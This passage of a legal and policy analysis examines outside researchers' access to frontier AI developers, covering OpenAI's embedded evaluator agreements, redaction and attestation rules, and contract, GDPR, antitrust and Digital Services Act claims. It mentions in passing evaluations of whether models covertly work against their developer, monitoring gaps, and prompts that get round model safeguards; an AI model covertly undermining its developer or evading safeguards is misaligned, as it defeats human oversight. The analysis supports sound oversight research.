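| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether it would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems, some staff | What staff say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | One run; OpenAI has not settled the scope of a second assessment |
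| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, some staff | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Use of its own tools on OpenAI's models | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

The agreements leave each evaluator some freedom within its subject. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments on the chosen run. But OpenAI acknowledged that this scope was narrower than METR's proposal for an alignment assessment, which envisaged a broad survey of misbehaviour. According to Mother Jones, METR wrote in that October proposal that evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. The written proposal and the narrower scope OpenAI published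 are unusually clear evidence of a partial refusal, although METR accepted the terms.

Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. OpenAI and Transluce "share the intent" to follow it with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, with access to more models. Goodfire's arrangement looks least like an audit, since its findings go mainly to the people training the models. There is some outside support for Goodfire's independence, though. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

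Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of an evaluator's team and chooses which employees the team may speak to. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Such an employee therefore couldn't report a problem to Apollo without OpenAI knowing. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to talk to people who are not on the list.

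### Redactions and declined attestations

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and the other on testing, internal use and detection. OpenAI can redact the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, though Apollo can explain how the redactions affect those conclusions.

Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI employees only if it can establish the information independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement confirming it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that and explain how the missing attestation limits its conclusions.

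Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, but Apollo has no logs to prove it and OpenAI declines to attest. Apollo can tell readers that it asked OpenAI to confirm something about monitoring and that, without the confirmation, it cannot conclude that OpenAI would have detected misbehaviour. Readers then know that OpenAI refused and roughly what the refusal affected, but not whether OpenAI refused because the engineer was wrong, because the answer would help an attacker, or because it was embarrassing.

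Apollo's right therefore does not entitle it to reviewable reasons. It lets Apollo tell readers about a refusal in its own words, but reviewable reasons would have to come from OpenAI and refer to a rule that someone else could apply. The terms Apollo announced do not specify when OpenAI must attest. Redactions come closer to being reviewable, because the pilot's rule against hiding material merely because it is unfavourable applies to them. But the announced terms do not provide an outside reviewer to apply that rule, so Apollo can only complain in public.

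Being able to disclose that a developer declined an attestation still has some value. A developer that expects readers to learn of its refusal has a reason to give the attestation, much as OpenAI had a reason to fill the gaps in the Hugging Face data. The pressure depends on how much Apollo can reveal about the attestation's subject. Readers would worry far more if they knew that OpenAI had declined an attestation about monitoring than if they knew only that it had declined one.

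### The dispute over employee-like access

Critics said the November agreements fell well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work, and that only two seemed able to speak to employees. thezvi welcomed the choice of partners but noted that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

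Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made similar complaints. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week at OpenAI he had watched evaluators bargain for small improvements in access that the company had already promised publicly. The three had seen the negotiations from the inside, though they may hold a grudge. The dismissals reportedly concerned how they had shared information with outside safety researchers, so their former colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell an embedded evaluator.

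OpenAI replies that there are no agreed standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the evaluators would have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. That is compatible with the criticism, because an evaluator can have very deep access to a training run and still be unable to follow a lead from one system to the next, which an employee could do by asking a colleague.

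The agreements also fall short of what the evaluators' letter requested. Apollo has considerable control over its findings, but Transluce cannot publish what it finds about internal models. OpenAI decides what counts as confidential for both. The letter's signatories wanted broad access, but OpenAI divided the work into four narrow subjects. The evaluators could also still face retaliation, because they depend on OpenAI for their next engagement. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

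### What a court could enforce

An evaluator with a signed contract can sue for breach, but the promise has to be definite. If OpenAI had agreed to give METR the monitoring records from a named training run and then withheld them without relying on an agreed exception, METR would have a good claim. It would have a weaker claim over its planned second assessment, because OpenAI described that as pending agreement on the scope, and courts rarely enforce an agreement to agree. Transluce would have the same difficulty with a follow-on project that the parties only intend to carry out.

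Apollo's complaint that OpenAI confined it to "one part of one model's training" falls between these cases. OpenAI's announcement offered "selected" models and training checkpoints for the first stage. Apollo could argue that the plural "models" means more than one, and OpenAI could reply that it was entitled to select. The signed contract would settle the point if it is more precise than the announcement.

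When a contract gives the developer discretion, the law modestly limits how the developer uses it. Most American states imply a duty of good faith into contracts, and English courts generally require a party to exercise contractual discretion honestly and rationally. An evaluator might rely on these rules if OpenAI redacted a finding as confidential when the information was already public. The rules would not help much if the developer had a plausible security concern, and courts do not use them to override a contract's express terms.

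An evaluator that wins in court may also gain little. Courts usually award money for a broken contract, and an evaluator that works without a fee, as METR did for the Hugging Face inquiry, would struggle to show a financial loss. A judge can order a developer to keep its promise but will hesitate to supervise months of cooperation between the developer and evaluators it no longer trusts. Under OpenAI's 2025 terms the contract is confidential, so an evaluator might have to ask the court to seal part of its claim.

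Even the organisations that benefited from Altman's pledge would find it difficult to enforce. American courts sometimes enforce a promise without a contract when someone has reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss, for instance by hiring staff for a project that never began. But "employee-like access" is vague, and an evaluator that later signed narrower terms would have trouble arguing that it was still relying on the broader pledge.

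A researcher whom the developer did not select has no contract with it. American courts sometimes let outsiders enforce a contract if the parties intended to benefit them. In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 can let them do so if the contract gives them that right or purports to benefit them by name or class. An unselected researcher benefits from these evaluations only as a reader of the published report, which would almost certainly not meet either test. The researcher could ask a selected evaluator to take on a particular question or add them to its team, but OpenAI would still have to agree to the question and, in many cases, approve the new team member.

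## Lawsuits between refused researchers and developers

A researcher who sues over a refusal asks a judge to decide instead of the developer, but has to show that the refusal broke a contract or a law. There is no reported lawsuit against a frontier developer by someone whose request for access it rejected or whose account it closed because of their testing, though a case could have escaped notice, especially in private arbitration. Any account of how a court would handle such a claim is therefore a prediction from general law.

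The closest recent cases concern other disputes. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion, a litigation-technology company, sued the US government in June 2026 over the directive that led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, not over a voluntary decision by Anthropic. A subscriber sued Anthropic the same month in *Kahn v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), but over the size of his usage allowance. Researchers have also sued a social media platform for data under the EU's Digital Services Act, which gave them a statutory right that users of AI models lack.

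Two hypothetical researchers illustrate the possible claims. The applicant works at a university, asks a developer for access to a model's activations, and receives a one-line rejection. The subscriber pays $20 a month for a chatbot and tests whether it will write phishing emails, until the developer closes the account for misuse.

| Claim | What the researcher files | Who decides, and by when | What the researcher can win |
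|---|---|---|---|
| Contract or consumer law | A court claim, or an arbitration claim if the terms require it | A judge or arbitrator, usually with no fixed deadline | Money, and occasionally a restored account |
| EU data protection law | A request to the developer, then a complaint to the data protection authority or a court claim | The developer normally has one month to answer; the authority must report progress or an outcome within three | An explanation, and human review of some automated decisions |
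| US antitrust law | A federal lawsuit | A judge or jury, often after several years | Damages, or an order to deal with the researcher |
| EU competition law | A complaint to a competition authority, or a claim in a national court | The authority or court, often after several years | An order to give access, or damages |

### Contract claims

The applicant usually has no contract to sue on. An application is a request for an agreement, which the developer has not yet accepted. The developer has also taken no payment and has not promised access. If the application form has its own terms, they probably favour the developer, as Anthropic's right to reject "for any reason" does.

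English law offers a modest exception. In *Blackpool and Fylde Aero Club v Blackpool Borough Council* (1990), a council invited bids for a concession to run pleasure flights, then disregarded a bid delivered on time because its staff had not emptied the letterbox. The Court of Appeal held that the council had implicitly promised to consider every bid that met its conditions. If a developer published dates and criteria for an access programme and then lost an application, the applicant could make a similar argument. But winning would establish only that the developer should have considered the application.

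The subscriber has a contract, but has probably broken it by asking for phishing emails. Longpre and colleagues explain that violating a company's usage policy also breaches its terms of service, and that the company may respond by closing the account or taking legal action. OpenAI's 2025 consumer terms let it close accounts for breaking its policies or for use that could cause risk or harm to anyone. The subscriber's best argument is that the developer misapplied its own rule, for instance by treating a permitted test as an attack.

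The subscriber might also invoke the implied duty of good faith, but California's Supreme Court confirmed in *Carma Developers v. Marathon Development California* (1992) that this duty cannot forbid conduct the contract expressly permits. If the terms let the developer close any account for any reason, the subscriber will probably lose. If the terms list the grounds for closure, the subscriber can argue that the developer cited misuse as a pretext, perhaps because it disliked an article the subscriber had published.

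The subscriber would need the developer's internal records to prove a pretext. American courts generally require each side to hand over relevant documents once a case gets past its opening stages, so the lawsuit might reveal reasons the developer had withheld. Claimants usually get fewer documents in arbitration.

OpenAI's 2025 terms required arbitration for most disputes with American consumers unless the customer opted out within 30 days. An arbitrator is independent of the developer, but normally hears the case in private and sets no precedent. The same terms capped OpenAI's liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous year. A researcher who had paid $20 a month for a year could therefore recover no more than $240, far less than a lawyer would cost. The cap does not itself prevent an order to restore the account, but judges are as reluctant to make such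 orders here as in disputes over evaluators' contracts.

Kahn's lawsuit is an example of a stronger consumer claim. He subscribed to Anthropic's Claude in June 2025 and upgraded to more expensive plans in January and April 2026. He alleges that Anthropic marketed those plans as offering five and twenty times the usage of its Pro plan. According to Hoodline's *SF AI Darling Anthropic Slammed With Class Action Over Max Hype* (2026), he is suing for breach of contract, negligent misrepresentation and violations of two California consumer laws. A court can compare the usage Anthropic advertised with what Kahn received. The subscriber with the closed account would need an equally definite promise, such as an advertisement saying customers may test the model for harmful behaviour.

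The two consumer laws Kahn relies on would not suit most researchers. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act protects people who buy for personal, family or household purposes, which excludes most professional research. Private claimants can use the state's False Advertising Law only if they have lost money or property, and the applicant has paid the developer nothing.

### Unfair terms in Europe

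European consumers have better protection against one-sided contracts. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. The directive's examples of terms that may be unfair include those that let the business end the contract at its discretion when the consumer cannot, and those that require arbitration outside the ordinary legal rules. Most AI subscriptions let customers cancel, which weakens the first objection. Subscribers could still object to a term that lets the developer end the service without notice or a serious reason.

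In two cases against Facebook in July 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the company's terms for removing posts and blocking accounts were invalid because they gave users too little procedural protection. Facebook had to commit to telling users in advance that it intended to block their accounts, giving reasons and letting them respond before it made a new decision. This came close to requiring an appeal procedure, although Facebook would make the new decision itself. A subscriber in Germany could argue that an AI developer's terms need similar safeguards. However, the court had weighed Facebook's rights against its users' freedom to express themselves to other people, and a court may give less weight to a private conversation with a chatbot.

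These rules protect consumers, whom the directive defines as people acting outside their trade, business or profession. Someone who tests chatbots as a hobby probably qualifies, but a university researcher using an account for a funded project probably does not. A doctoral student who uses a personal subscription is a harder case. In 2018 the EU's top court held that the privacy campaigner Max Schrems had not lost his consumer status in a dispute over his private Facebook account merely by publishing books and lecturing on the subject and raising funds. That case concerned which country's courts could hear him, but the student could cite it by analogy. The applicant gains nothing from these rules because they have no contract whose terms a court could strike out.

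### Automated refusals under the GDPR

A claim under EU data protection law does not require a contract. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects individuals whose personal data a company handles, and it covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. The applicant and the subscriber can both use it if they apply or subscribe as individuals, but a university or laboratory applying in its own name cannot.

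Article 22 restricts decisions that a company bases "solely on automated processing" and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with that person, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least offer human intervention and a chance to contest the decision.

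The applicant cannot use Article 22 if the developer's staff genuinely considered the request, however short their reply. Article 22 may apply if software rejects the applicant after an outside service's identity check, as some users of OpenAI's trusted access programme reported. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), a case about credit scores, the EU's top court held that an automated score can itself be a decision if another company relies heavily on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. A rejected researcher might therefore have a claim against the identity service as well as the developer.

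Article 22 covers only solely automated decisions, so the subscriber's claim also depends on what the developer's staff did. If a classifier closed the account and nobody checked, the decision was solely automated. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI deactivated a man's account after flagging him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that a human safety team restored it the next day. If the allegations are accurate, the closure may have been automated, but the decision to restore the account was not. Human review takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the reviewer has real influence over the result. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts had been little more than symbolic.

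The researcher must then show that the refusal had a significant effect. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Uber's drivers had lost a source of income. The subscriber has lost a $20 service and can replace it with another chatbot, unless they were halfway through a study of this one, in which case the loss could delay a doctorate or breach the terms of a grant. A researcher who loses an established project probably has a stronger case than one who fails to obtain $1,000 of credit.

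A researcher who wins a claim under Article 22 still does not get an independent appeal, because the developer's own staff carry out the human review. A data protection authority or court can decide whether the developer reviewed the case properly, but normally not whether the researcher deserves access to a model. Developers may also be reluctant to reverse a ban because they could be sued for doing so. After OpenAI restored an alleged stalker's account, the woman he was allegedly harassing sued the company, and a Californian court ordered it to keep the account locked until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

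The United Kingdom relaxed its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. British companies may now make more decisions without human involvement, but people significantly affected by those decisions can still make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

### Reasons and trade secrets after Dun & Bradstreet Austria

A person subject to an automated decision can also ask for an explanation under Article 15 of the GDPR. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet had carried out an automated credit assessment and found that CK could not be relied on to pay. It argued that trade secrecy meant it did not have to explain its scoring any further.

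In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The company had to explain the decision clearly enough for her to understand which of her personal data it had used and to contest the result. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation would not be enough. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the outcome might be.

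For the subscriber, an adequate explanation might be that the classifier counted 40 requests for phishing emails in one day and would not have closed the account if there had been only five. The subscriber could then reply that all 40 came from an approved study. "You violated our usage policy" would almost certainly be inadequate. An applicant who failed an automated identity check could also expect to learn which information caused the failure, such as a university profile that didn't match their passport.

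The developer may answer that these details are trade secrets because a fraudster could use them to avoid detection. Under the ruling, it must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the researcher may see. The Court of Justice also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when disclosure would endanger a trade secret. Authorities and judges must balance the interests in each case. They might allow the developer to withhold the classifier's exact thresholds but require it to identify the prompts that led to the closure.

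This procedure comes close to providing reviewable reasons, because someone other than the developer can compare the developer's explanation with the confidential evidence. But the right covers only how the developer used the researcher's personal data. The researcher cannot use it to obtain the model's activations or to learn why a committee thought another project more important. Enforcing the right can also take years. An Austrian court ruled for CK in October 2019, but the enforcement authority then accepted that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, even though the company had provided no further information. The EU ruling came in February 2025.

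### Refusal to deal under American antitrust law

Competition law can force a powerful company to deal with someone it has refused. In the United States, a refused researcher would probably rely on section 2 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits monopolisation. The researcher would first have to prove that the developer had monopoly power, or a dangerous probability of gaining it. This would be difficult because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another, unless a court accepted that access to one company's model was a separate market.

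The most helpful precedent for refused researchers is *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands Skiing* (1985). A company that owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen ended a joint ticket it had long sold with the owner of the fourth. It then refused to sell lift tickets to that rival, even at the retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company, in part because it had ended a profitable arrangement and appeared willing to sacrifice revenue to weaken a competitor.

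The Court interpreted *Aspen Skiing* narrowly in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). Verizon had allegedly given rival phone companies poor access to its local network, which a telecommunications statute required it to share. The Court described *Aspen Skiing* as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability and found no similar violation. Verizon had not voluntarily dealt with its rivals in this way before, so its reluctance did not suggest that it was giving up profitable business to exclude them.

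The applicant's case is weak under both decisions because the developer has never sold the applicant access to activations. The subscriber can show that the developer ended an existing relationship and gave up $20 a month, but not that it did so to eliminate a competitor, because a person who publishes tests of a chatbot does not sell a rival one. Private plaintiffs must also have suffered the kind of harm that antitrust law is meant to prevent, and a lost research project is not usually a loss of competition. The plaintiff in *Trinko* was a law firm that bought its phone service from one of Verizon's rivals, and three of the justices would have dismissed the case solely because the firm was the wrong plaintiff.

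Business customers that compete with a developer resemble the plaintiff in *Aspen Skiing* more closely than researchers do. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool that Elon Musk's SpaceX had just bought. CNA's *OpenAI to end agreement with SpaceX's AI coding tool Cursor* quotes Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell as saying his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". Cursor could point to years of cooperation and a rivalry between the two owners. OpenAI could reply that its contract allowed it to cancel after a change of ownership, and that it did not trust SpaceX to obey its terms. According to Truell in AI Central's *Access Revoked*, OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, which would make it harder to show that losing them harmed competition. It is unclear whether Cursor has sued. Even if Cursor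 sued and won, an individual researcher would still have to prove an effect on competition, and the developer could object that an order to open its model compelled speech.

### Refusal of access under EU competition law

EU law is more favorable to claimants who are not competitors. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits a company from abusing a dominant market position, and anyone harmed by an infringement can seek compensation. A researcher must still prove that the developer is dominant and that its refusal could restrict competition.

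The traditional test comes from *Bronner* (1998), in which a newspaper publisher refused to let a rival use its home-delivery network. Arnold & Porter's *The CJEU's Preliminary Ruling on Art. 102 TFEU* (2025) explains that access had to be indispensable to the rival's business, with no actual or potential substitute. The refusal also had to lack an objective justification and be likely to eliminate all competition from the rival.

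In 2025, the EU Court relaxed the requirement that access be indispensable, in a case about Google's refusal to make Android Auto work with JuicePass, an app for finding and booking electric car chargers. Drivers could still use JuicePass on their phones, so Android Auto was convenient but not essential. According to the press release on the *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), the refusal could still be an abuse because Google had built Android Auto partly for other companies to use, and because access would make JuicePass more attractive to consumers.

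The two tests roughly correspond to black-box and white-box access. A developer builds its API for outside customers, so the *Android Auto* test could apply if it refuses one access. It normally builds activation-reading tools for its own staff, so an applicant seeking activations would have to meet the stricter *Bronner* test and show that they were indispensable to a business. A study of that model could not use another model's activations instead, but an academic study is not usually a business.

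A company that sells security testing might succeed where both hypothetical researchers would fail. Suppose it uses a dominant developer's API to find flaws in customers' chatbots, and the developer closes its account while launching a testing service of its own. Access makes the company's product more attractive, and the refusal could reduce competition in security testing. The market would not have to be fully established, since the EU Court said that identifying a potential or hypothetical one can be enough. The subscriber has no obvious market to identify because they sell nothing.

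The developer could defend the refusal on security grounds. Google could refuse to make the app compatible with Android Auto if doing so would have compromised the platform's security or integrity, or was technically impossible. It could not refuse merely because it had not yet built the necessary template, a standard design for connecting that type of app. Without a valid justification, it had to build one within a reasonable time and could ask for appropriate payment. By analogy, a dominant AI developer that cited a staff shortage might get more time and a fee, but not a permanent right to refuse. It would have a better defence if it could show that the requested access would let an attacker copy the model.

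The Italian case took more than seven years. The app's developer, Enel X, asked for access in September 2018 and complained to Italy's competition authority in February 2019. Google published an experimental template in October 2020, and the authority fined it about €102 million in April 2021. Italy's highest administrative court largely upheld the decision in October 2025 but ordered the authority to recalculate the fine, according to Conventus Law's *Italy*. The complaint may have helped long before the final judgment, since Google published the template while the authority was still investigating. A refused researcher might hope for a similar concession, but would first have to persuade the authority that the case was worth investigating.

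### Claims against researchers who test without permission

A developer can also sue a researcher who continues testing. The subscriber's phishing tests may have breached the contract, and opening a new account after a ban may breach it again. To recover substantial damages, however, the developer must prove that the breach caused it a loss, and a few hundred chatbot replies cost it very little.

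*X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* shows how hard it can be for a company to claim for damage to its reputation. The Center, a non-profit that studies online hate, criticised X for leaving hateful posts and disinformation on its platform. X sued in 2023, claiming that the Center had broken the platform's terms by scraping (automatically collecting) posts for the research. Much of the money X demanded was for advertising it had lost after the Center published its findings.

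A federal judge in California dismissed X's lawsuit against the nonprofit CCDH on 25 March 2024 (*Order (granting CCDH's Motion to Dismiss)*, 2024). He concluded that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (quoted in Kolodny, *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*). He would not let X use a contract claim to recover losses from advertisers' reactions to the published research. The Knight First Amendment Institute says in *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers* that it and other civil liberties groups had filed a brief supporting this position. X appealed, and there is no reported ruling on the appeal.

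The decision would help a researcher whom an AI developer sued over an embarrassing paper. It would help less if the developer could prove a direct loss, such as the cost of repairing a system that the tests damaged. Because it came from a trial court, it does not bind judges in other cases. It also gives researchers no right to an account, so the developer could still stop their work by closing theirs.

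The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. Violators can be prosecuted, and those they harm can sue. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, academics wanted to create fake profiles to test job websites for discrimination, but feared prosecution because the sites' terms prohibited fake profiles. In March 2020 a federal court in Washington held that breaking a consumer website's terms would not by itself violate the Act. It dismissed the case as moot because the planned research was not a crime.

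The Supreme Court interpreted the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to search. The Court held that his improper purpose did not make the search a violation of the Act. It described access as a gate that is either up or down, so a person exceeds authorised access by entering a part of the system that is closed to them. The Court did not decide whether a written policy can close the gate or only a technical barrier can.

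On this reasoning, a subscriber who asks forbidden questions through a working account is probably not hacking. It is less clear whether using a prompt to get round the model's safeguards counts as hacking, because a developer might call those safeguards a gate. The subscriber could reply that the prompt only produced text from a model they were allowed to use. Using a flaw to download the weights or read other customers' conversations would be much easier to classify as unauthorised access.

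The risk increases once the developer has told the researcher to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company had violated the Act by getting round a technical block and continuing to access Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. A developer could make the same argument against a banned subscriber who returns under a false name or a refused applicant who borrows a colleague's credentials. To sue under the most commonly used part of the Act, the developer must show at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The judge in the *X Corp.* case also dismissed X's hacking claim because X had not alleged the kind of technological harm that the Supreme Court associated with the Act in *Van Buren*.

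Justice Department policy is that federal prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The definition that Longpre and colleagues quote covers testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw. It plainly covers searching for a flaw that would let someone steal customer data, but perhaps not testing whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to women. The policy does not prevent a developer from suing, and the department can change it. Copyright law's ban on bypassing technical protections creates a separate risk, although regulators can grant exemptions.

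European criminal laws also differ in how they treat researchers. The preamble to the EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems says that breaking terms of service should not by itself lead to criminal liability. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 made unauthorised access a crime and, as enacted, had no specific defence for good-faith research.

Some developers have promised not to take legal action against certain researchers. In a 2024 post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Longpre and some of his co-authors noted that OpenAI had extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after seeing their proposal. Anthropic and Meta also protected some security research, but kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A researcher who relies on such a policy should save a copy and follow its disclosure rules, because a court may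 need evidence of what the developer authorised at the time.

The post also pointed out that when *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI alleged in court that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to obtain evidence. OpenAI made the allegation in a motion to dismiss, not in a claim of its own, so the allegation did not establish that adversarial prompting is illegal. A researcher without the newspaper's legal resources might still abandon a project after receiving a letter that made the same accusation.

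## Researcher access and appeal rights under the EU Digital Services Act

The EU's 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA) gives some researchers a right to a company's data even without a contract. It also gives some users a right to an explanation and an outside opinion when a company closes their account. The right to data applies only to the largest services, which the European Commission designates individually after they reach 45 million average monthly users in the EU.

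### Which AI services the Act covers

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI had until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties that come with designation. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites, and ChatGPT can search the web before it answers. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* quotes the Commission as calling it "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine".

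It is less clear whether the designation covers conversations in which ChatGPT answers without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the 159.1 million EU users OpenAI reported were users of its search function, only part of ChatGPT's audience. They conclude that the designation covers the search function, and they see a case for treating the ordinary chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. The Commission could agree, since Business Standard reports that it can investigate ChatGPT's related systems "where applicable". For now, a researcher's safest request is one about answers for which ChatGPT searched the web.

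ChatGPT appears to be the only standalone chatbot among the 28 services the Commission has designated. Its designation does not help someone who wants to study Anthropic's Claude, and researchers cannot assume that it covers OpenAI's API. AI features inside a designated service are easier to access under the DSA. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is using the DSA to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, draw readers away from news sites.

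### Public and non-public data

Article 40 of the DSA has separate rules for public and non-public data. For data that anyone can see on the service, a researcher applies to the company, which must provide it "without undue delay". The researcher must be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding, protect the data and show that the research needs it, but does not have to belong to a university. This route probably yields much less data from a chatbot than from a social network, because most chatbot conversations are private. It might cover advertisements or conversations that users have chosen to publish.

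Researchers who want non-public data apply to a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. Each EU country has one, and the one where the company has its European base makes the decision. For ChatGPT, this is Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator. If the coordinator approves the project, it gives the applicants vetted researcher status and orders the company to provide the data. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050*, which took effect on 29 October 2025, sets out the detailed procedure.

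Research on either public or non-public data must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to elections, public health, children or fundamental rights. Research on non-public data may also examine whether the company's measures against those risks work. A study of whether a model has improved at mathematics would not qualify. A study of phishing in Kiswahili would have to show that the phishing affects people in the EU.

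### One application from filing to mediation

Suppose a team at a university in Lyon wants to know whether ChatGPT misinformed voters before the French presidential election in spring 2027. On 1 March, the team applies for a sample of election questions that users asked in March and April, with users' names removed, and a list of the websites ChatGPT consulted for each answer. It also requests the results of any tests OpenAI ran before changing how ChatGPT selects sources.

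The team applies through a portal run by the Commission, either directly to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, or through the French one, Arcom, which makes an initial assessment and forwards the file. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* encourages EU-based researchers to start with their own regulator because the Irish regulator expects many applications. Coimisiún na Meán accepts documents only in English or Irish. It makes the final decision either way, and its deadline runs from the day the team submits the application, even if Arcom receives it first.

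Every member of the team must prove affiliation with a research organisation and declare independence from commercial interests relevant to the project. The DSA's preamble counts civil society groups that do scientific research in the public interest as research organisations, but an unaffiliated individual cannot apply. The team must also disclose its funding, explain why it needs each type of data, describe its security measures and promise to publish its results free of charge. OpenAI must publish a catalogue of the data it holds, but the team may also request data the catalogue omits.

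The table gives the latest date for each step in this example, allowing for weekends and Irish public holidays.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date | Who must give reasons | Who can contest the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator sends OpenAI a "reasoned request" for the data, or refuses | 80 working days | 25 June 2027 | The regulator, to the team, if it refuses or needs more time | The team, in court, after a refusal; OpenAI, by seeking an amendment or in court, after a request |
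| OpenAI asks the regulator to amend the request | 15 days | 12 July | OpenAI, to the regulator | The regulator decides |
| The regulator accepts or rejects the amendment | 15 days | 27 July | No express duty to give the team reasons | OpenAI, through mediation or in court; the team, only in court |
| OpenAI asks for mediation | 5 working days | 4 August | OpenAI, to the regulator | The regulator may decline to take part |
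| The parties appoint a mediator and begin | 20 working days | 1 September | Nobody | Either side may withdraw |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days | Late October | The mediator records the outcome | The regulator's decision stands if there is no agreement; either side may go to court |

The regulator's refusal at the first step comes close to giving the team reviewable reasons. If the regulator says the team's plan for protecting users' conversations is inadequate, for example, the team can compare this with the published conditions and either improve the plan or challenge the refusal. But the EU rules do not create a specialist appeal body, so the team would have to use whatever procedure Irish law provides, probably judicial review. The team could also be left without a decision for a long time, because the regulator may extend the 80 days if it explains the delay and sets a new date,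 and the regulation does not limit how late that date can be.

OpenAI can seek an amendment only on the grounds that it does not have the data, or that providing the data would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative. For example, OpenAI might argue that its test results would reveal how it ranks sources and offer a summary instead.

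The regulator then considers how well OpenAI has supported its claim, how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether the conditions of access already prevent that harm. It can consult independent experts. It could also require the team to examine the results in a secure environment that prevents copying. Under the regulation's preamble, commercial concerns are a reason to change the means of access, not an automatic reason to refuse it. This process differs from OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, under which OpenAI judges such objections itself.

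The procedure still gives OpenAI more opportunities than it gives the researchers. Only OpenAI can request mediation, which it must pay for, and the regulator decides whether to invite the researchers. If the regulator accepts OpenAI's summary as a substitute for the full results, the researchers cannot request mediation. The regulation has no clear rule on whether OpenAI must hand over the data while mediation continues.

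A contested application could therefore take almost eight months. That delay would be acceptable for a study of a past election, but too long for a study meant to warn voters before an upcoming one. If OpenAI ignored the final request, the Commission could fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It is unclear whether the team could also sue OpenAI directly, because the court decisions so far concern public data.

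### Whether "data" can include a model

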